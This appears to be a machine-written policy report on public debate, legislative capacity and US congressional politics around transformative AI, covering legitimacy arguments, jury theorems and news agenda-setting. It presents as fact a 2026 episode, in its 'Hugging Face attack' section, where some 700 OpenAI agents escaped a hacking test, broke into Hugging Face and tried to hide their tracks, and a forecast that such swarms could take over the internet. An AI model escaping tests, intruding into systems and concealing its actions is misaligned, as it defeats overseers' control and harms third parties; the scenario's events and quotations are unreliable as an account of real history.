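# Public debate and legislative capacity in the governance of transformative AI

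## What public debate about transformative AI would involve

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Its governance is the laws, institutions and company rules that determine who may build such systems and on what terms. People who study the subject disagree about whether the public should debate those terms before anyone settles them or whether companies and experts may settle them alone. They also disagree about legislative capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, time and procedures that let a legislature understand a subject, make law on it and oversee the result. The United States Congress gets most of the attention because most of the leading frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) are American. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

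Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas superintelligence is defined by its ability, which exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field. AFP, in *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), still described superintelligence as a theoretical point. Software that did most office work as well as a competent clerk might transform an economy without being superintelligent, and a law against superintelligence would leave it legal. Legislators also define superintelligence differently, so two bills on it may cover different systems.

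### The decisions at stake

The most basic decision is whether to build superintelligence at all. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Yet his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He and Sanders therefore disagree mainly about whether a ban would hold and how far careful development can reduce the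 risk.

People who want AI built must still decide how fast to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed "pacing", under which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that researchers can learn something from current models, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and in November he asked for legal speed limits on it. He also wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), that democracies can slow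 down only by as much as their companies lead China's.

A speed limit limits risk indirectly, but a government could also try to limit risk directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project favours a maximum enforced by independent assessors, such as a rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk a month. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.) A risk of 1% every month adds up to about 11% over a year, which many people would be astonished to see permitted by law. The group concedes that the scheme needs long preparation and that regulators might execute it badly. Assessors can estimate how large a risk is, but even better auditing would not settle how much of it a population should bear, or in exchange for what, because that is a question about values. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official,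 said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the public tolerates significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

Public debate would also have to address who should control AI. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei himself has listed AI companies among the dangers because they own the data centres, have the most expertise and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of users every day. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, applies this concern to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to set. Giving control to government would still leave open what form that control should take. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early* (Summers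 and McDaniel, 2026), an interview on the American broadcaster NPR, describes three models: an industry association that writes voluntary standards, as the film studios have; a public agency like the Securities and Exchange Commission; and a hybrid like FINRA, the body through which stockbrokers regulate themselves and which can refer violations to the government. Congress would also have to decide whether federal law should preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject.

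Who gains from transformative AI depends partly on tax and public spending. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed capital accounts, tax incentives, a larger safety net and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay that workers lose when they move to a worse job. This decision requires a legislature more clearly than the others do, because a company can slow its own research without anybody's permission but cannot levy a tax or create a national benefit.

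### Opinion, consultation, deliberation and voting

Calls for the public to "have a say" in these decisions can mean different things. Public opinion is what people think, usually as reported to pollsters. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, but that figure does not show which remedy they would accept. Someone who gave that answer might support Sanders's ban or want only outside inspectors, and might change their answer on hearing that a slower pace would delay new medicines. People also express their opinions about AI through more immediate issues. When McDaniel asked candidates what he had forgotten to bring up, they immediately mentioned data centres, which he thinks stand in for wider worries about jobs and safety. A voter who opposes a data centre may be worried about superintelligence, a child's prospects or the electricity bill.

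In a consultation, a government asks people for their views but makes the decision itself. American agencies do this whenever they publish a proposed rule and invite written comments. Officials must consider the comments but do not have to follow the majority, and commenters do not have to respond to one another.

Deliberation is discussion in which participants give reasons, hear counterarguments and may change their minds. It can happen in a parliamentary committee or in a citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose members by lot to represent the population. Deliberation may produce only advice, whereas a binding vote settles the matter whether or not anyone has discussed it first. The United States holds no national referendums, so only members of Congress cast binding votes on federal AI legislation. Citizens vote for those members, and each vote has to reflect their views on AI together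 with their views on other issues, such as the war in Iran and the price of groceries.

In this report, public debate means an open exchange of reasons in which people with opposing positions answer each other before a decision is made. It overlaps with deliberation but is looser, because it takes place in newspapers, hearings and campaigns, where most speakers want to persuade an audience and do not intend to reconsider their own views. Poll results and consultation responses may inform public debate, but they do not amount to it, because people can state their views in them without answering objections.

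### What a legislature does

A legislature represents citizens by bringing their views and interests into decisions, makes law, and oversees officials and companies. Oversight means checking how they behave, mainly through hearings, demands for documents and control of public money. For example, in December 2026 members of the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, over fears that more powerful chips could have reached China. A hearing like this can expose a problem without leading to a law.

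None of these tasks requires a legislator to be an engineer. McDaniel remarked that nobody insists the Speaker know how to build a nuclear bomb before Congress may regulate one; members set the goals and need to know which experts to trust. That standard seems right, but it is harder to meet for AI than for prescription drugs because so many of the people with first-hand knowledge of the newest models work for the companies Congress would be regulating.

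A US bill begins when a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces it. It goes to a committee, whose members may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on. Most bills die there because the chair never takes them up. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, where a simple majority can pass them. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, and a cloture vote to end debate normally needs 60 of the 100 members. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. Each stage at which one actor or a minority can stop the bill is a veto point. Unfinished bills lapse when the two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. That will happen to the pending AI bills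 in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Polarisation

Polarisation depends on both how far apart the parties are and how united each one is. If the parties are far apart on average but each contains many dissenters, those dissenters can still form a majority across party lines. Dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation, is separate. Two politicians may want the same rule on AI testing and still refuse to vote for each other's bill because neither wants to give an opponent a success.

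In September 2026, views on AI regulation crossed party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, spoke separately in favour of restrictions at the same Washington event, according to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Republicans disagreed among themselves. The party has usually preferred to leave regulation to the states, but its House leaders supported broad bans on state AI laws, and members attached to states' rights joined many Democrats in opposing the bans. These divisions left room for unusual coalitions, but Summers and McDaniel attribute the slowness of Congress to a problem wider than AI, a "partisan maximalism" in which nobody gains by cooperating. They cite the federal budget, since Congress has not passed its regular spending bills through anything like the normal process since the 2019 fiscal year. If they are right, members could agree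 about AI and still fail to legislate.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the recess

There are three questions to ask about any public debate: whether it occurs, whether it is good, and whether it affects the decision. A debate can occur without being good, and a good debate can fail to affect the decision. For now, a good debate is one in which speakers give reasons, get their facts right and answer the other side. Later parts of this report discuss how researchers have measured the quality of debate in parliaments. The events of July to September 2026 made the subject urgent and are a useful case.

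Hugging Face runs a site where developers store and share AI models and code. In July it disclosed that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without constant supervision, had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped the test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research gave fuller accounts on 26 August, the latter two having investigated independently. The Hindustan Times reported in *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* that about 700 agents had taken part and many had tried to cover their tracks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

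Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei nevertheless treated the attack as a reason to slow the whole industry, because a more capable swarm with the same disposition might do far worse. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, though he did not present this timeline as a calculation. His essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, publicly accused that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Berkowitz, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's general direction within nine hours. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace for automated AI development.

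Objections came the same day. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, it would show that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which firms obtain rules that suit themselves. Amodei had already addressed the point about China by limiting how far he thought democracies should slow down, so the two sides did respond to each other's arguments on that point. Much of the rest of the debate had little substance. Musk's endorsement was three words long, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed to be worked out.

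In the House, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called on Monday 14 September for immediate action. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, replied on Tuesday that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, and that companies wanting to slow down should do so. On Wednesday the House left for a seven-week campaign break, after less than two weeks in session during August and September, as Shutt reported in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*. Johnson made two claims that are hard to reconcile. He said Congress would not be "caught flat-footed" because a bipartisan task force had published a 273-page report in December 2024, but he also said members could not yet turn its recommendations into law because they lacked the latest information from inside the companies.

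The recess by itself proves little about AI. When the warnings peaked, only three or four days of the session remained, too few to write a sound law on anything. Republican leaders also had other reasons to leave, including the campaign and a vote on impeaching the defence secretary, which they would have had to hold if they had stayed another day. The response to earlier work is better evidence. Congress already had the task force's report and a comprehensive proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but WVIA describes the leaders of both parties as indifferent to such efforts. Democrats seemed content to wait until they had a majority.

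The September debate was good in places but produced no federal law before the election. It had more effect on the companies. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, OpenAI said it would do the same, and later that month several firms signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

Amodei argued for a slower pace partly on the grounds that it would leave more time for public deliberation. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier development, similarly says a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. In either case, someone has to decide to slow down before the deliberation has taken place. By early December, AP reported, legislators were circulating several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, but had no clear consensus on the core ideas. They had not agreed on preemption or on whether the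 Senate should create a new AI committee.

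## Arguments that these decisions need public debate, and the objections

Some defenders of public debate think people have a right to a say in decisions that will govern or endanger them, even if a company would have chosen just as well alone. Others think debate produces better decisions. A debate that goes badly, as much of the one in September 2026 did, weakens the argument about better decisions much more than the argument about rights. Citizens, similarly, keep the right to vote after voting foolishly.

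### Power and authorisation

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has developed the argument from legitimacy in most detail. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) he defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. Applied to AI companies, his argument runs as follows:

- Premise 1: Anyone who governs other people needs authority to do so, and good results do not supply it.
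- Premise 2: The ultimate source of that authority is the community subject to the power, which grants it through democratic procedures.
- Premise 3: Companies that run widely used AI systems partly govern the people who depend on them, and no community has authorised them to.
- Conclusion: These companies lack authority over those people until the community grants it.

Lazar asks what the holders of any power use it for, how they exercise it, and who they are. A company that trains its models to respect human values has addressed only the first question at best. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Lazar finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures often impeccable, but thinks it has no authority to govern because it exists only because Facebook decided to create it.

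He also imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes theft and assault impossible. Its designers issue no orders or threats, yet residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose what is possible. AI companies also seldom coerce anyone, and their power over people comes mainly from shaping what those people can do and find out. According to New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI*, democracy requires a fair and equal procedure for collective decisions, so wider access to these companies' products does not remove the problem.

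Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, made a similar argument to a US Senate committee. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), she said it is not justifiable for free peoples to live under powers that determine their basic liberties and opportunities but over which they have no say. She applied this only to AI that affects those liberties and opportunities, and she thought many warnings of human extinction were wildly exaggerated. The argument from legitimacy therefore does not depend on a forecast of catastrophe, and would apply even to a perfectly safe system that decided who could get a mortgage.

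So far the argument supports only authorisation, which a population could give by voting without any discussion. To support public debate, it needs the further premise that people cannot properly authorise what nobody has explained to them. Lazar holds a similar view. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), he thinks that those who use computers to govern owe the whole community an explanation, so that it can judge whether they are using their power properly. The political philosopher John Rawls similarly required governments to justify their power with reasons accessible to all citizens. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligent ruler whose reasoning citizens could not follow would not meet Rawls's requirement.

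Developers may answer that they do not govern anybody. Lazar himself accepts that people need no further authorisation to act within a domain that is properly theirs, and a company might say that training a model on its own computers is such an act. The liberal tradition also limits what majorities may forbid. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, gives the example of norms that stop Christians from forcing others to attend church, and warns against a form of democracy that discovers the majority's values and pressures minorities to conform to them. A majority's distaste for AI-written novels would be a poor reason to ban them.

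This objection succeeds for a great deal of AI, and Vallor concedes as much when she says that many types and uses do not affect fundamental liberties. It is much weaker for frontier models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a developer's private experiment had already affected another company. A liberal can defend people's freedom to take risks with their own property without defending experiments that put others' property at risk.

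Another objection is that democratic governments have already authorised companies to make these decisions. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that wider public participation in AI would not meet a real need for legitimation and would duplicate existing governance structures. Companies do operate under corporate, contract and criminal law, which elected legislatures can change. But Congress has never decided whether anyone may build superintelligence. Its inaction is weak evidence of approval, because most bills die without a vote, often for reasons unrelated to their merits.

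### Consent to imposed risk

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and when there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

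The argument for the second condition starts from the common moral belief that nobody may expose other people to grave danger without their consent. Superintelligence, on this argument, would expose everyone to such danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10%. Since most people have not consented, the argument concludes that developers should not proceed until they do. One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that proceeding without a global consensus behind superintelligence would also be unfair, because everyone would share the risks but only some people would share the gains.

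The two conditions are independent, since scientists might agree that a system was safe and the public might still refuse it, for instance because it would make human work worthless. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the Statement's preamble, which mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction. Stuart Russell, who also signed the Statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but leaves out the second, which would give the public a veto even over a technology that worked as intended.

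A requirement of consent is plausible only if a population can consent collectively, through a procedure that its members have reason to accept even when they lose. If every affected person had to agree, a single objector could block almost anything, including overhead flights and power stations. The Statement does not name a collective procedure, so it is unclear whether a series of polls would be enough to show "buy-in" or whether a referendum or an act of a legislature would be needed.

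In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow from the poll, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first under strict rules.

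A ban would also impose risks on people who had not agreed to them, including patients who might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that its proposed treaty, which might last for decades, would forgo beneficial capabilities and create some risk of authoritarianism. Supporters of the treaty can reply that humanity could end a delay but could not reverse its own extinction. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not help patients who would die during the delay. Under the consent argument, developers have no right to settle this trade-off for everyone else, but the argument does not show that a public that understood both sides would choose the ban.

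### How much risk is acceptable

Assessors can estimate a risk, but deciding how much of it to accept depends on values. If training in computer science gives no special insight into questions of value, and if citizens have an equal claim to settle the questions that affect them all, then the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher, takes this view at Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin. She wants people who promote the public interest to contribute their values and to resist companies that present their decisions as purely technical.

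Google and Apple made a decision of this type during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lazar recounts in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace people who had been near an infected person. The apps would have worked best with a central database that human contact tracers could use, but it would have reduced privacy. Apps could run properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple designed, and the companies chose a decentralised version that could not support manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they weighed privacy against health correctly, but he argues that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

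Sometimes a value judgement is much harder to see. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to forecast whether defendants will reoffend. According to the Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, researchers found that the program prioritises preventing new offences over avoiding unnecessary detention, and so tends to favour jail. A judge who reads only the risk score may not know that somebody has already made that choice.

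Democracies nevertheless often delegate decisions about acceptable risk to experts. A drug regulator decides which side effects are tolerable for a given benefit, and few voters want to make those decisions themselves. An AI agency could similarly weigh the likely damage from a cyberattack against the benefits of a new model, and it would do so more consistently than the public, which tolerates road deaths much more readily than deaths in air crashes.

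Delegation is a strong objection to the idea that the public must make every such judgement itself, but not to public authority, because somebody has to delegate. Lazar allows an institution to get its authority from another that is itself properly authorised. An agency could therefore set the acceptable level of risk if a legislature had debated its mandate, could change it and could hold its officials to account. A company's safety team may be equally able, but its mandate comes from the company.

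### Whether a diverse public reasons better

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends democracy on the grounds that it finds better answers. Her premise is that people who think differently catch mistakes that similar people share. Since the public is more diverse than any panel of experts, she argues, inclusive deliberation should outperform individual experts, however capable they are.

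A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 offers some support for trusting the judgment of large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, such as guilty and not guilty, and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Voters are competent if each is more likely than not to be right, and independent if one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

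Suppose that 101 people vote and that each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of

C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. If p is 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time, although each member does only slightly better than a coin. With 1,001 voters the figure is about 99.9%. If p is 0.45, however, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

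Independence is just as important. If all 101 voters copy one newspaper that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right no more often than a single voter. A much weaker influence lowers accuracy nearly as much. Suppose each voter has a 30% chance of copying the newspaper and otherwise makes an independent judgement that is right 55% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall. But when the newspaper is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls to 0.7 × 0.55, or 38.5%, and the majority is almost always wrong. Overall, the majority is right about 55% of the time, compared with 84% if the voters were independent. With a 10% chance of copying, it is right about 74% of the time.

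In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List show that when jurors all see the same evidence, enlarging the jury cannot protect them if that evidence is misleading. Discussion does not easily solve this problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a fundamental tension between competence and independence. For example, a shared briefing may teach voters more about a subject but also give them all the same errors. This is a serious difficulty for AI, since much of the evidence about the newest models comes from the few companies that train them. If millions of people debated after reading the same flawed safety report, they could all end up making the same mistake. Bringing independent investigators into the debate would help because it would add evidence.

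Landemore relies more heavily on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which others summarise as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates it with four options, here called A, B, C and D, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The ablest problem solver can improve only A to B and C to D, and another can improve only B to C. If every starting point is equally likely, the ablest solver reaches an average value of 0.75 and the other about 0.69. But starting from A, a team made up of copies of the ablest solver stops at B, while a team with both solvers continues to C and then D.

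Romaniega argues that the theorem's assumptions make this result almost inevitable. The theorem assumes that all solvers rank the options identically, that none of them ever makes a solution worse, and that someone in the pool can improve any option short of the best. Under assumptions he considers more realistic, he proves that ability matters more than diversity. He also thinks the original theorem, properly applied, would favour a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The assumption of identical rankings is particularly unrealistic for AI. Sanders and Sacks disagree about a ban on superintelligence, and much of a public debate would be about that disagreement.

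Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan argues for epistocracy on different grounds in *Against Democracy* (2016). Because one vote almost never changes an election, voters have little incentive to study politics, and many who study it anyway think like sports fans. Brennan thinks people have a right not to be ruled by incompetent decision-makers, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. If voters make systematic mistakes about AI, they resemble the group with p at 0.45, and a larger electorate makes a wrong majority decision more likely.

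Brennan's argument is strong against putting technical questions to a referendum. It is less persuasive as a case for leaving AI to its developers, who know the most about it but also stand to gain from particular answers. Brennan also treats ignorance as fixed, whereas members of a citizens' assembly have time to study and a real chance of affecting the result. The knowledge argument holds in a modest form, because nurses and teachers know things about how AI affects their work that its designers do not. A process that leaves them out will miss relevant facts, but a general debate will not necessarily answer a technical question better than specialists would.

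### Acting before control becomes difficult

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can easily change how it develops but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. City planners could easily have limited the car before they built suburbs around it, but at that point they had little reason to.

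One argument for early debate is that some decisions about AI are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall all the copies. The public needs to debate such decisions while their effects are still uncertain, because there may be nothing left to decide by the time the evidence is complete.

The main objection comes from the same dilemma, since early debate takes place when people know least. Amodei makes a version of this point when he argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. A law written that year around chatbots might well have failed to cover swarms of autonomous agents. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken. Vallor gives the example of steamboats, whose engines often exploded. The US government began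 regulating them in 1838, and although the first rules did not work well, successive laws improved them over decades.

After steamboat explosions killed passengers, legislators could still amend the law. This kind of gradual correction suits most harms from AI, such as unfair hiring software, if the law can change quickly enough, but it would be useless against an irreversible loss of control. For risks of that sort, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) places the burden of proof on those who want to build artificial general intelligence to show that the risks are manageable. It explicitly does not call for a ban. The proposal creates a problem if researchers can get the necessary evidence only by building systems close to the dangerous ones, because someone would then have to decide how close they may go. That decision is again partly about acceptable risk.

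### What participation costs

Himmelreich also objects that involving more people in more decisions about AI consumes resources, which he thinks leads to injustices of its own. If a regulator held a public meeting on every new model, for example, lobbyists could attend far more of them than a parent working two jobs. He also considers broader participation morally short-sighted and the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

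Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight plausible-looking arguments that they consider misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Himmelreich opposes leaving AI to companies and wants governments to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions. That is compatible with a public debate about what those bodies are for.

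*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* raises another objection, that discussions of AI and democracy expect disinterested argument to replace struggles for power. It argues that the realistic hope is for democracy to moderate those struggles enough to produce civil peace and some good policies. On this view, a trade union that opposes automation to protect its members' jobs is a normal participant, and nobody should dismiss its case for that reason. Public debate can include the union, because participants do not have to be impartial.

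### Secrecy and competition with China

Sacks and Johnson warned in September that slowing down would help China. The same reasoning is also an objection to public debate, which takes time and may reveal information that a rival could use. If China built dangerous systems first while Americans were still debating, Americans could lose their say over AI altogether.

Vallor told the Senate committee that new AI techniques are unlikely to remain state secrets for long, that China has its own reasons to keep AI under tight control, and that a proliferation of unregulated systems would endanger everyone. Her first point weakens the case for secrecy but leaves a case for speed, since a lead of a few months might still matter in a military crisis. She was also speaking in 2023, when AI systems were much less capable. The Stimson Center responds differently, by counting accountable government as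 part of winning the race. This fairly describes what many Americans hope to protect, but the Center does not estimate how much delay protecting it would cause.

The need for secrecy can justify withholding some details from the public. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and committees of Congress already oversee intelligence agencies partly in closed sessions. But citizens do not need those details to discuss whether they want superintelligence or what risk they would accept to get it before China. As for speed, Lazar accepts that an emergency may justify unaccountable power, but he thinks emergencies should be rare, and a technological race that lasts for years does not easily fit that exception. Even if a real emergency called for a quick decision, that would not show that the head of a company should make it.

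### People who have no vote

Lazar's second premise is that authority belongs to the community subject to a power. For a frontier model, that community may include most of the world, but Congress represents about 4% of the world's population. If an American company risks a global catastrophe, Congress cannot consent on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify which public must agree. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the institute, said it had asked "humanity" about developing superintelligent systems, but the accompanying poll covered only the United States.

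Strictly applied, the principle would mean that no national legislature could authorise superintelligence. An international treaty would come closer to satisfying it, although many of the governments that signed would not have been freely elected. This seems to limit what debate in Congress can achieve, but it is a poor argument for less debate. A company board has no better claim than Congress to speak for foreigners, and American legislators can refuse a risk on behalf of their own citizens and hear evidence about its effects abroad.

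### Authorising aims and debating rules

People who call for public debate may mean that the public must authorise the aims of AI policy, or that it must debate each technical rule. The aims are the broad decisions described earlier, from whether to build superintelligence to how to share the gains. A technical rule might set the amount of computing power above which a developer must test its model, or specify how evaluators should check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

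The arguments from legitimacy, consent and values all support the claim about aims, and none of the objections defeats it, although any national authorisation would be incomplete because it would leave out people abroad. The claim about rules has much weaker support. Only the argument from knowledge favours wide participation in technical questions for its own sake, and mainly where ordinary people have relevant experience. Voter ignorance, the burden of participation and the need for some secrecy all count against such participation. Vallor insists that AI needs democratic legitimation, but expects professional standards and organisational policies to help govern it alongside legislation.

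In practice the boundary between aims and rules is blurred, because a technical choice can contain a value judgement that no legislator considered, as happened with COMPAS. The Stimson Center proposes that federal agencies publish the criteria and known limitations of the AI systems they use, along with a way to appeal, so that people can find such judgements and challenge them. A limit on catastrophic risk like the one the AI Futures Project favours would need the same safeguards. If a legislature debated the figure of 1% a month but left its measurement to assessors, one competent assessor might estimate the risk at 0.5% and another at 5%. The rule for choosing between them would then determine how much danger the public bore, so the legislature would have reason to debate that rule too.

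## How news coverage brings AI before the public

People cannot authorise the aims of AI policy unless they know there are decisions to make. Few read safety reports or watch committee hearings, so most depend on the news. According to agenda-setting theory, news coverage influences which issues people consider important. According to indexing theory, reporters tend to limit the range of opinion in their stories to the range they hear from powerful officials. If both theories are right, an issue that legislators do not discuss gets less coverage, voters then care less about it, and legislators face less pressure to take it up.

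### Agenda-setting

Editors have room for only a small part of each day's news, and they give some stories more space or a better position than others. Readers who see a subject on the front page day after day tend to conclude that it matters, and may give it more weight when they vote. This can happen even if they reject the newspaper's opinions. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

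In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw tested whether voters consider the issues emphasized in the news to be the important ones. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted the political coverage of nine newspapers, magazines and television networks into 15 categories. The correlation between the emphasis in prominent stories and the emphasis in voters' answers was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the comparison covered only a handful of main issues, so a very high correlation was more likely to occur by chance.

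McCombs and Shaw accepted that the correlation did not prove coverage had caused the voters' judgements. Reporters might have been following the voters' concerns, though that is less likely because none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. A bigger problem is that the Vietnam War would have filled the newspapers and worried the voters even if neither had influenced the other.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The number was very small until 2015, rose to a peak in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023 after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Agenda-setting theory predicts that the surge made AI seem more important to readers, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for themselves, so it is hard to separate the effect of the coverage from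 the effect of using the product.

*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers extended agenda-setting theory from which issues people notice to which features of an issue they notice. For example, someone who reads about AI mostly as a race with China may judge a proposed law by its effect on that race, while someone who reads mostly about layoffs may judge it by its effect on workers.

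An issue can also be prominent without getting much discussion. In 1968, between a quarter and a third of the prominent coverage of the three presidential candidates analysed the campaign itself, including the candidates' chances of winning. An AI bill could similarly get a lot of coverage about which party would benefit from it and very little about what it would do.

### Indexing

In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* that leading news organisations "index" the range of views they carry to the range in mainstream government debate. Reporters covering a policy turn to senior officials because they are easy to reach and can affect what happens. The reporters learn where the officials disagree and treat that disagreement as the range of serious opinion. Academics, campaigners and other outsiders appear mainly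 when some powerful official already holds a similar view. If the officials stop disagreeing, the outside critics drop out of the coverage too, and editors may stop treating the subject as news. Bennett thinks this can happen without anyone ordering it, and many journalists sincerely consider it democratic because voters chose the officials.

One of Bennett's examples is El Salvador. American networks questioned the conduct of the country's leaders while Congress was arguing about human rights there, but largely dropped the story after 1984, when both parties in Congress accepted a new Salvadoran president. Bennett raised this with Tom Brokaw, the anchor of NBC's evening news, and Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

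Bennett tested the theory on the *New York Times*'s coverage of the contras, rebels whom the Reagan administration was supporting against the government of Nicaragua. He found 2,148 relevant articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986. Two coders read the summaries in the newspaper's index and recorded who expressed an opinion and which side they took. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US officials and only 139 from Americans outside government. For three years a majority in the House opposed military aid, but it gave way in 1986 after a campaign that accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Critics outside government then almost disappeared from the newspaper, although most of the public still opposed the policy.

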